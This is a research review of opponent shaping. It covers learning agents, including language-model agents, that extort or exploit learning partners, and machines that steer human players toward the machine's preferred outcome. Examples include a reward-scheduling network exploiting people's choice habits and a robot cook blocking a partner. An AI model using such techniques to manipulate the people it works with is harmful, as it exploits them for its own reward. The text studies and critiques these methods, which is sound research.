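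To calculate this term, the agent needs the partner's policy, payoffs, learning rule and step size. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent against any partner other than a naive learner, including another LOLA agent, and that the step size LOLA assumes may differ from the real one. LOLA also looks only one update ahead.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues put their probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for naive pairs. Against a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other. In the Coin Game, two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's policies chose coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate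 those policies from play, the figure dropped to about 60 per cent, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

### A learning run as one long game

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) shape a partner's learning without using derivatives. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole learning run as one episode of a larger game, in which each step is a complete game of the prisoner's dilemma. After each step, the partner updates its policy as usual and the shaper picks its policy for the next one. After 100 steps, the run ends and both players start again from random policies. The shaper is trained on its total reward from the whole run, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn by trial and error which early choices change the partner in ways that bring the shaper higher rewards later.

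M-FOS therefore needs no formula for the partner's learning and no access to its payoffs. But in the prisoner's dilemma it observes the partner's five probabilities after every game, which nobody could do with a person. In the Coin Game it observes only past play.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its partner −2.14. These scores are close to those in the invented case when x is just above 1/2. There, the partner still does slightly better by cooperating every time, and it then earns about −2 while the agent earns about −0.5. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a fixed strategy can extort another player in this way, by tying the two scores together so that they favour the extortioner but cooperation is still the other player's best response. The naive learner did even worse than that, and worse than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. Lu and colleagues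 found that M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating enough, and then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection, too quickly for the partner's small updates to catch up.

LOLA had earned only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, despite having an exact model of it. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but this result is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each opponent. Only the genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of a large set of policies, produced a policy that exploited LOLA. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA each scored about −1.03.

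Two M-FOS agents cooperated, averaging −1.01. This depended on a training schedule in which each agent first played only naive learners, then met other M-FOS agents increasingly often. Shapers without such a schedule can do badly together. In the chicken game, two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 each if neither swerves. LOLA learned to go straight, which made most other learners swerve, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

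### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why shapers sometimes cooperate. An extortioner cooperates more when its partner does, so anyone learning to play against it earns more by cooperating more. When two extortioners meet, each therefore gains by cooperating more with the other. In the paper's experiments, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other.

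Cooperation depended on having naive learners in the group. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them updated during a run, so none could learn that reciprocity changes what a partner learns. In a mixed group, learning-aware agents moved from defection towards extortion by training against naive learners, and from extortion to cooperation by training against one another.

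Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA in the same way. A LOLA agent models the other player as it would be after a few naive updates. This model stays close to the real player, which is also a shaper. When they had LOLA look many updates ahead, the modeled player differed greatly from the real one and cooperation broke down. A LOLA policy trained to look 20 updates ahead extorted a new naive learner, so the low scores came from two extortionate policies, neither of which yielded to the other, rather than from simple defection.

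COALA-PG, an algorithm from Meulemans and colleagues, corrects an error in how shapers assign credit. Learning programs usually play a batch of games in parallel and update once from all of them. In a batch of B games, a move's influence on the update is divided by about B, but the updated policy is used in every later game. A shaper therefore has to credit each move with the later rewards from the whole batch. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, and when Meulemans and colleagues applied its update rule to a neural network that reads the full history of play, the network defected from the start. With the same network, COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with other COALA-PG agents, without being given information about which it was facing.

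Shaping can also leave the partner better off. In the game CleanUp-lite, apples grow faster when someone cleans a river, and players can freeze each other with a zap. Agents trained with COALA-PG got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners did more than their share of the cleaning, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

### Inferring the partner within one game

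In all of these experiments, the partner learns by updating its parameters between games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead use agents that adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. These agents are sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything so far. Their parameters stay fixed during the game, but their behavior changes in response to the history they have seen.

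Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Because its opponents varied, the agent learned to identify each opponent's strategy and switch to the best response before the game ended. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its tendency to adapt to get more cooperation than it gave back. When two such extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their learned policies.

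Agents reached the same result without these separate stages when they played half of their games against fixed strategies and half against another learner. They ended in mutual defection if they were told whom they were playing or if they never played the fixed strategies. Cooperation thus depended on the agents having to discover who their partner was. The study did not include a myopic version of the extortioner, but its frozen victim gives a clean comparison, because any change in the victim's play during a game must come from the other player's actions in that game.

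Researchers have also tried to make the shaping rule more general. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that designers have to retrain M-FOS and COALA-PG for each new game. It introduces an algorithm that learns an update rule from play. When in use, the algorithm does not need the partner's policy or parameters.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the larger-game approach to language models. Both players in their experiments were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. In each round, both players received a prompt with the payoffs and the last pair of moves, and each answered with one letter.

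A trial consisted of five games of 20 rounds, with five such sequences running in parallel. The naive player updated after every game. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, using the total reward from all five games, so its training covered several of its partner's updates. Its method, ShapeLLM, also added to the prompt a running count of how often each result had occurred since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The shaper received no information about its partner's parameters or updates beyond their effect on these counts.

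Garcia Segura and colleagues used three games with room for exploitation. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game, they included matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two further games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. The last was a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average rewards per round:

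| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with extra reward | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The shaper's 3.96 is therefore close to the maximum, and more than extortion can explain. A player who defects is guaranteed at least 1, so an extortioner has to cooperate about a third of the time to make cooperating worth as much to its partner, which limits its own score to about 3.67. The averages in the table imply that the partner cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds while the shaper almost never did.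 By then the partner defected so rarely that it had very little chance to learn from experience that defecting scored higher, and it did not act on the payoffs, although they were in its prompt every round.

Several checks support the main result. Shapers earned 3.95 or more against partners that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, though the researchers trained a new shaper for each starting rate. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper's reward fell to 3.50 and its partner's rose to 0.53. When the researchers reversed the order of the actions, both models cooperated almost always at the start, and some pairs kept doing so until the researchers added a term that encouraged exploration.

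In the most important control, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of results. Both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, and they stayed even in matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner earned 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but the two models' starting habits had favoured it. When the researchers changed the letters that its partner used for the two actions, those habits changed, and the better-informed learner lost every time, earning 1.00 to its partner's 3.00. A shaper facing that same partner earned 2.99.

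So richer observations alone do not produce the effect. The control does not show which part of ShapeLLM does produce it, because the informed learner's counts were reset to zero after each game, while the shaper's lasted for the whole trial. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the shaper also learned at a tenth of the naive learner's rate, and a player that changes slowly gives the other more time to adapt. Testing a naive learner with lasting counts and the shaper's learning rate would separate the effects of these two factors from that of the longer horizon.

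Training can also make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) confirms in several model families that ordinary reinforcement learning makes the models play greedily. It then applies Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes how training scores each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the altered score as the agent's own advantage plus a term that multiplies the partner's advantage by the agent's accumulated advantage so far. Training therefore favours actions that help the partner when earlier rounds went well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when they went badly. The language models trained with this method in the 2025 study cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors,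 and resisted agents trained specifically to exploit them.

### From learning programs to people

M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners over many complete learning runs, each with a freshly reset partner. A designer can't reset a person, so they would have to train the shaper on many different people, or on simulated partners, and hope that the next person learns in the same way. LOLA did worse in the Coin Game when it had to estimate its partner's policy from play, even though the partner was another LOLA agent with the same kind of network. With a person, the designer would have to guess both the policy and how it changes.

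The programs also learn slowly. ShapeLLM trained for 200 to 300 epochs, so its partner changed gradually over at least 20,000 rounds. A person who is losing nearly every round can read the payoffs and change strategy at once. But even quick learning gives limited protection. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that could see the shaper's next policy and work out the best response to it before each game. The shaper's average payoff fell from −0.51 to −0.71. It stayed well above the −1 from mutual cooperation because the best response to an extortioner's current terms is to accept them.

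A partner who accepts a loss now to force better terms later would stop an extortioner. Lu and colleagues point out that this requires the partner to realise that the extortioner can change too, which naive learners cannot represent. A suspicious person can, so in this respect people may be more like the second shaper in these experiments, whose presence turned extortion into cooperation, than like the naive learner. Later experiments with people test how they respond to extortion.

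The frozen agent of Weis and colleagues is perhaps the closest of these partners to a person, since it adapts within 100 rounds, using what it has seen rather than thousands of small updates. But it had trained only against fixed strategies, so it had no experience of another player trying to steer it. The extortioner had trained at length against that exact agent.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to the human case by shaping the partner's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. The agent adds a term to its ordinary update for how its behaviour changes the partner's internal state, and the paper shows that LOLA is a special case of the same mathematics. The method still needs an exact formula for how the partner revises its beliefs. A programmer can supply one for a simulated partner, but for a person the formula would be a guess, and the accuracy of the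 calculated influence would depend on that guess.

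## Experiments in which people face a machine that learns as they play

In 2020, Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments in which a machine adapted directly to people, without a formula for how people learn. Each had 20 participants from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants moved a mouse or a finger left and right to try to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed the person's cost, which depended on the position they chose and on a number the machine chose. Participants never saw the machine's number. The machine also had its own cost to reduce.

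Write h for the person's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and m for the machine's number. The costs are

Person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine: m²/2 − hm + h²

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, and the machine would do best with both at 0. The researchers chose the coefficients so that each kind of equilibrium falls at a different point.

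| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum (reverse Stackelberg) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

At the consistent-conjectures outcome, each side has a correct estimate of how the other responds and does its best given that estimate.

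### A machine that follows the person

In one experiment the machine used gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. If the person stays still, the machine's cost is lowest when m equals h. Each step therefore moves m some fraction α of the way towards h:

m_new = (1 − α)m + αh

The researchers tried seven values of α, in random order, in 40-second trials. They sometimes swapped left and right between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

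With α at 0, the machine kept m at −0.2. The person's best position for a fixed m is m/3 − 2/15, which here is also −0.2, the Nash outcome. With α at 1, the machine copied the person at once, so m equaled h. The person's cost was then 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg outcome. As the machine became faster, people's median positions moved from the Nash outcome to the Stackelberg outcome. At each extreme of α, they did not differ significantly from the predicted outcome and differed clearly from the other.

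People thus got the benefit of leading a machine they couldn't see. When the machine follows instantly, anyone who tries a new position sees the bar after the machine has responded. When α was 0.003, the response was much slower. The machine updated 60 times a second, so it took almost four seconds to close half the distance to the person. Someone trying out positions more quickly than that would mostly see what happens when m stays put. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine's speed would have made no difference if people had also used plain gradient descent, treating m as fixed at every step.

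The fast machine influenced people, but this wasn't shaping, because the machine gained nothing from the change. Its cost is 0.020 at both outcomes, while the person's cost fell by almost half.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the experiment with two-dimensional versions of the game and 30 people in each version. Faster adaptation again moved play from Nash to Stackelberg and lowered people's costs, while the machine's cost hardly changed. Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots showing what their cost would be at nearby positions, instead of a circle showing only their current cost. This display moved play back towards Nash and left them worse off. The dots were accurate only for the machine's current action, so a person who follows them to the lightest spot ignores how the machine will respond and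 loses the advantage of leading.

### A machine that estimates how the person responds

In the next experiment, the machine played a straight-line rule, m = Lh + ℓ, and changed the slope L between pairs of 20-second trials. The two trials in each pair differed only in the constant ℓ. Changing ℓ shifted both m and h, and the machine divided the change in the person's median position by the change in its own to estimate the person's slope, the amount by which h changes when m rises by 1. It then adopted the rule that would minimise its cost if that slope were fixed, and repeated the procedure over ten pairs.

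The machine starts with a slope of 1, copying the person, and the predicted slope of the person's response is −0.2. The machine's best rule against that response has a slope of about 1.17, but the machine's calculation doesn't account for the change in the person's best response under the new rule. If the person responds perfectly, the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.030 after one update. Further updates move the machine's slope towards 1.35 and its cost towards 0.043, while the person's cost falls to 0.060.

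People roughly followed this prediction. By the last pair, the slopes on both sides were statistically indistinguishable from the consistent-conjectures values. The actions had moved toward their corresponding values but had not reached them. Here too the machine changed people's choices without shaping them, and this time it ended up worse off. It had estimated their responses well but chose its next rule as if that rule would not change them.

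### A machine that learns which rule to play

The remaining experiment used the same screen and costs. The machine again played a line, m = Lh, starting from a slope of 1, but now it tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials and compared its own median cost under each. It then changed the slope in the direction that gave the lower cost. This is also gradient descent, applied to the machine's rule instead of its action. Because the comparison includes the person's response to each slope, the machine needs neither the person's cost function nor an estimate of it.

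If the person responds perfectly to a slope L, they settle at

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

This is 0.2 when L is 1, and 0 when L is 5/11. In the second case the machine also plays 0 and has no cost. Over ten pairs of trials, people's positions moved from the Stackelberg outcome to the machine's optimum. The final slope was still significantly above 5/11, but perfect responses would have brought it only to about 0.47 by then.

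The person ends up with a cost of 0.096 instead of 0.080. Chasnov and colleagues describe this as optimising the machine's cost at the human's expense. That is true compared with the Stackelberg outcome, where the experiment began, but the person still does better than at the Nash outcome, where their cost is 0.144. People also had little at stake. The display showed the square root of the cost, so the loss made the bar only about a tenth taller, and everyone received the same two dollars however they played. The result might be different if people lost real money by being steered.

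People could be steered while responding optimally because the machine's rule determined which combinations of h and m they could reach. These combinations lie on a line through the machine's optimum, and the machine could change the line's slope, L. If a person at 0 moved slightly to the right and m stayed fixed, their cost would rise at a rate of 2/15. But the machine raises m by L for each unit the person moves, and a higher m lowers the person's cost at a rate of 22/75. When L is 5/11, the two effects cancel. Moving left brings no improvement either, so 0 is the best point on the line, and a person who searches carefully will find it.

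The steering works only on people who notice the effects of the machine's responses. Someone who always treated m as fixed, as the shaded dots of Isa and colleagues encourage people to do, would move to m/3 − 2/15 each time, and no slope would then get the machine's cost below 0.016. That person would be harder to steer, but their own cost would be about 0.108, which is higher than at the machine's optimum. To do better, a person would need to accept a loss now to force better terms later, a defence that also works against extortioners. That is a lot to expect of people who saw neither the machine's actions nor its cost and had been told only to keep the bar small. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a machine could reason one level higher than such a person, though they saw no such escalation.

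Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to shaping. People's choices changed, the machine's cost fell, and the machine arrived at the slope by following that fall. The machine that instantly copied the person had the same cost function but treated the person's position as fixed, and its cost stayed at 0.020. It is only an approximate myopic control, because it was a different learner and faced different people. Whether the learning machine was itself myopic depends on what counts as one interaction. If each moment of play counts, the machine took later moments into account, because it judged a slope by the median cost of a whole trial. If each trial counts, it was myopic and influenced choices only within the current trial. People didn't play another machine afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the change outlasted the rule. The designers also chose a line that passes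 through the machine's optimum, which left the machine only the slope to learn.

Variations on the experiment support the result. The machine reached its optimum with other participants when it started from a slope of 0. In another test, the researchers moved the optimum to each of nine points on a small grid, and people's actions followed. The result also held with cost functions that weren't quadratic. The statistics for the main experiment are weaker than they look. In the preprint, the test values and effect sizes fit about ten data points, not the stated sample of 20. The final actions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.06, and a test with so few data points can easily miss a real difference. Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, and they still claim in the abstract that one algorithm can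 steer play to the machine's optimum.

A machine could also find the right slope by working out what the person is trying to minimise. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that estimates a person's cost function during play. Ten people performed a tracking task, alternating between a minute of active effort and a minute of being passive. The controller's estimate of how much weight they gave to position levelled off within about 15 seconds of activity and dropped quickly once they became passive. Each person and the controller settled into what the paper calls "apparent Nash equilibria", so the controller was adjusting to people rather than leading them. But in the game of Chasnov and colleagues, the steering slope of 5/11 follows from the person's cost function, so a machine that could estimate that function in 15 seconds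 would not need ten pairs of trials to find the slope.

Learning machines can also reach outcomes that suit both sides. *Cooperating with machines* reports that an algorithm called S# established cooperative relationships with people in five repeated games, chosen to represent different kinds of conflict. Cooperation alone doesn't meet the three conditions, since people might also have cooperated with a machine that ignored its effect on them.

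### Playing tag with RILI

In the game of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine used a formula to learn one number. RILI has to train neural networks, and Parekh and Losey tested whether it could do so from scratch with people. In their game of tag, a version of the pursuit game, 22 people took the place of the hidden target and chose points on the circle by clicking on a screen. The agent started each round halfway between the centre and the top of the circle and made ten moves. People saw where it finished and then chose their next hiding place.

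In early trials, everyone fled to the point directly opposite the agent. Parekh and Losey wanted people to follow a variety of rules, so they limited each move to a quarter of the circle. People could otherwise play as they liked. Some kept changing direction to throw the agent off, while others moved steadily away from its last position. The limit made the partners more varied, but it did so by forbidding the response people had chosen for themselves, which would have been easy to predict.

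Each person played against both RILI and LILI without knowing which was which, and half of them met RILI first. Each agent kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 interactions per method, or about 680 per person. RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI, counting a catch whenever the agent finished within half a radius of the person. This is good evidence that RILI can learn to find people who move in different ways. However, because learning carried over between players, the study trained only one agent of each kind. The last player faced an agent that had already learned from more than 14,000 interactions, and a second training run with the same people in a different order might have produced different results.

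An agent can catch people more often just by predicting them well, so Parekh and Losey looked for influence by counting how often people hid in the upper half of the circle, which was nearer to the agent's starting point and therefore worth more to it. They expected people whom the agent did not influence to hide there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 interactions, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

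The difference between the two methods doesn't by itself show that RILI drew people upwards. If LILI had driven people into the lower half, RILI would come out ahead even with a share of exactly 50 per cent. That baseline is also uncertain, because the last 1,000 interactions cover only one or two people, and one player's preference for one side of the circle could move the share well away from half. The step limit adds to the problem, because a person at the top can't leave the upper half in one move. Each hiding place therefore depends heavily on the one before, and a run of rounds in the upper half may reflect little more than a single choice.

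Parekh and Losey seem to have treated each round as a separate piece of evidence in their statistical tests. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of measurements. With one pair for each of 22 people, its Z value can't exceed about 4.1 in size, but they report 12.8 for catches and 6.2 for influence. The significance levels are therefore of little use in judging whether the results would hold for another group of people.

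Even if RILI did draw people into the upper half, a myopic version might have done the same. An agent that predicts well finishes in different places from one that predicts badly, so people running away from it will hide in different places too. Parekh and Losey compared RILI only with LILI, which also has a long-horizon objective. The study therefore offers some evidence that people's choices changed in the agent's favour, but none on whether RILI learned its behaviour because of that change. Researchers could test this by training several RILI agents with and without the long horizon, each on its own group of players, and comparing where the groups hide.

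### Building towers with a robot arm

RILI needed thousands of rounds to learn tag, too many for most work with a physical robot. Parekh and Losey therefore trained it on simulated partners before a second study, in which 11 people sat across a table from a robot arm. The person and the robot each had the same five coloured blocks. In each interaction, the person picked a block for their tower, and the robot, which couldn't see the choice, tried to pick the same one. The robot got a higher reward the closer its hand came to the person's block, plus a bonus if the person had picked the block on the far right, which was the easiest for the arm to reach.

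Before working with people, the robot practised for 10,000 interactions with a simulated partner that switched at random between three rules: pick the block farthest from the robot's last choice, copy that choice, or go through the blocks in order regardless of the robot. The human partners then had 30 interactions with RILI and 30 with LILI. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people. The other person had, probably by accident, used a pattern from the simulated training when partnered with LILI and an unfamiliar one with RILI.

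LILI reached for the middle block 86.7 per cent of the time, although the people working with it chose that block in only 33.6 per cent of interactions. The middle block, like the centre of the circle in the pursuit game, is the safe choice for a robot that can't predict its partner. RILI took more risks, choosing the middle block 24 per cent of the time, close to the 22 per cent of the people working with it. It chose one particular end block 39 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the people.

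These results show that RILI could carry over what it had learned from simulated partners and recognise a real person's pattern within 30 interactions. They provide much less evidence about shaping, because Parekh and Losey had asked people to decide on a pattern beforehand, to avoid choosing at random, and to use the same pattern with both robots. Anyone who had chosen to go through the blocks in order would do so whatever the robot did. A pattern could also include a response to the robot, such as copying it, but people were not supposed to reconsider that response during the task.

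The bonus for the right-hand block gave the robot a reason to influence those who did respond to it. There is no clear sign that it succeeded. People who spread their choices evenly over five blocks would pick one of the two ends 40 per cent of the time, and with RILI they did so 41 per cent of the time. (A shift from the left end to the right would not show in the combined figure.)

In an earlier study, Parekh and colleagues gave the robot the goal of getting people to build a particular tower. The robot passed four blocks across the table, and the order in which people stacked them depended on how it had arranged them. If someone builds from the bottom up, for example, the robot should place the tower's bottom block closest to that person. The researchers report that people built the desired tower in fewer than 35 interactions, even though they responded to the robot in different ways.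 This study tests influence more directly, because the robot's reward depends on changing what people build. The robot in the example succeeds by learning how a person responds to its arrangement, and it doesn't need to change the way they respond.

LILI had the most visible influence in the later study. Two of the 11 people had decided to help the robot by picking whichever block it had picked last. Since LILI nearly always picked the middle block, they did too, and LILI got its best scores with them. Their choices changed and the robot gained, which satisfies two of the three conditions. Parekh and Losey attribute the habit to caution, and a cautious robot would go to the middle whether or not anyone copied it. But LILI had also practised with a simulated partner that copied its choices, so it could have learned that staying in one place improves its score. Training a myopic version of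 LILI with the same simulated partners would show whether caution alone produces the habit.

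## Policies learned from records or models of human behaviour, then tested on people

Training one RILI agent took 15,000 rounds of tag with people. Trial and error on that scale is slow, and outside a game it could hurt someone, since a car that learns by experiment how to influence other drivers will try many bad ways first. Researchers can avoid this by training an agent on records of what people have done, or on simulated partners that imitate those people. They then freeze the policy and test it on new people. Freezing also makes the results easier to interpret than those from tag, because every participant faces the same agent.

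The weakness of this approach is that records cover only the situations that came up. An agent that learns to influence people may lead them into new situations, where the records and any model built from them are a poor guide to what people will do. The only way to find out whether the agent really influences people is to test it with them.

How far the results apply to an ordinary partner depends on what the agent controls. In some of these studies, the agent acts beside a person and has the same moves a second person would have. In others, it sets the person's rewards or the task conditions, which drivers, teammates and opponents can seldom do.

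### Influence pieced together from recorded games

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. For each soup, they put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, then plate and deliver it. To train an agent for the game, researchers recorded 25 games of 1,200 time steps played by pairs of people. Twenty used the ordinary rules, under which every soup is worth the same. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, and the partner did not know this.

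The researchers then changed the rules and recalculated the rewards in the records to match. In one kitchen, soups delivered by the agent's human partner counted double, and in another, soups containing only tomatoes did. The people who later played with the agent did not know about these bonuses, so the agent could only collect them regularly by changing what its partner did.

The agent learned by conservative Q-learning. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a), its estimate for taking action a in state s, towards

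r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum covers every action available there. This causes trouble when the learner has only records to go on. Some of those actions never occur in the records, so their estimates are guesses, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high. A learner that could act would try these actions and find out its mistake. A learner with a fixed set of records never does, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

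α ( log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) )

Here a_rec is the action in the record and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the largest estimate for that state. Training thus lowers the estimate for any action that looks better than the recorded one, unless the rewards in the data raise it again.

The same updates allow the agent to learn behaviour that nobody in the records showed. Suppose a player in one game picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on a counter near their partner, and nothing comes of it. In another game, a plate is already on that counter, and the partner takes it, plates the soup and delivers it ten steps later. If an ordinary soup is worth 1, this delivery is worth 2 under the new rules. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99 per time step, the situation with the plate on the counter is then worth about 1.8. The first game contains that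 situation too, so the update credits almost all of this value to putting the plate down. The two situations need not match exactly. The researchers described each one by 64 numbers, mostly the positions of things relative to the agent, and the network gives similar estimates for similar numbers.

The trained agent did much the same with people. In one game it put a plate near its partner and left to fetch ingredients for the next soup, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the finished soup. The researchers found parts of this behaviour in the records but no complete example.

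Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. On average, the agent earned more than a program that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only the ten best games, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent in a simulator with a population of other programs. It did so under the ordinary rules and on both new tasks, where the differences were larger. An imitator can hardly do better than the people it copies, and the recorded players had been playing for different rewards.

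A higher score could simply mean that the agent cooked better. The researchers cite as evidence of influence that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but almost any pair would earn little in the first quarter of a game because the pots start empty.

A further experiment, which included a better check, used two more open kitchens where one cook can stand in the other's way. All-tomato soups again counted double. Blocking the onions helps only if the partner is heading for them, so the agent has to keep track of what its partner is trying to do. An encoder turned the last four states into eight numbers and was trained so that those numbers predicted the partner's next action. The policy received these numbers along with the current state. LILI has a similar encoder but assumes that the partner's strategy stays constant throughout an interaction, whereas here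 it could change at any step.

For this experiment the researchers recorded 20 new games per kitchen. They told one player about the tomato bonus and the other only that some information was missing. These records therefore did include attempts at influence, and the agent had to learn when to use it.

With the same ten people, the agent that tracked strategies earned the most. Agents that saw only the current state did far worse. An agent that saw the same history but had no separately trained encoder came closer, and a version of LILI adapted to work from records was well behind. When the researchers paired each agent with a script that always picked up onions, all the agents earned about the same, so the advantage depended on having a partner who could respond. In one game with a person, the agent blocked the onions only until its partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own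 work.

This is good evidence of influence within a game. The agent's training took no account of any later game, so if a game counts as one interaction, the training was myopic. Nobody tested whether people kept choosing tomatoes when they later played with a different cook. A useful control would be to train the same learner on records of partners who ignore it, and see whether the learner still blocks the onions. Setting the discount factor to 0 would not be a useful control, because the reward arrives only on delivery and an agent that ignored later steps could not learn to cook.

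The agent had only the moves that a human cook has, so the results should apply to other partners who share a workspace. However, they cover two kinds of influence. The partner can ignore a plate that the agent puts on the counter, but loses an option when the agent stands in front of the onions.

### Agents that decide which choices pay

An agent has far more power over someone if it decides which of their choices will bring a reward. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find out how well designers could use that power. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a cent, but not what the other option would have paid. The designer wants the participant to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The rules require exactly 25 rewards on each option, so the designer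 can't make the target pay better and has to rely on when the rewards are available.

A designer could rely on a psychological rule of thumb, such as placing the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end because first impressions matter. The designer could also search for the schedule that works best on a mathematical model of how people choose. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules to search, and more if the schedule can respond to the participant's choices. Dan and Loewenstein compared these approaches in simulations with a Q-learning program as the participant. The search worked well when it used the right model, but did worse than the rule of thumb when it used CATIE, a rival model of choice.

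Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, learned the model from data instead of choosing one. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the competition's task. The network keeps a running summary of past choices and rewards, and uses it to give a probability for each possible next choice. To fit it, they adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the choices people had made.

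The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one against it. Before every choice, the second network set whether each option would give a reward, within the limit of 25 rewards per option. It was itself rewarded whenever the first network chose the target, and was trained to maximise its total reward over the whole session. In the test with people, participants made the choices, and the first network only processed their choices and rewards to update the summary that the second network used as input.

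The second network learned to put rewards on the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and on the other option when the participant was unlikely to choose that one. A participant who had settled on the target therefore never saw most of the other option's rewards. Many people went back to the target after trying the other option once without success, so the network often placed a reward on the other option for the next choice, when the participant was unlikely to find it. If a participant switched away from the target, the network rewarded the target more often for a while.

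The fitted network chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, while 157 new people chose it 70 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new people may have differed from those whose choices were used to fit the network. Another possible cause is that training exploited errors in the fitted network that people do not share. The researchers tried to limit such errors by keeping the networks small, with between three and ten units in those used to model people.

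One entry in the competition did equally well without learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a set of hand-written rules, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), based on the idea that people like patterns. The rules first reward every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, and shorten the intervals again towards the end. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The other option is rewarded only when the target would have been rewarded too, or in the last few trials, when the remaining rewards have to be assigned.

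The results are comparable because all of this work used the same task. Someone with no preference would choose the target half the time.

| How the schedule was designed | Who was choosing | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the others last | Q-learning program | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised for Q-learning | Q-learning program | 64% |
| Fixed, optimised for CATIE | Q-learning program | 53% |
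| Responsive, optimised for Q-learning | Q-learning program | 70% |
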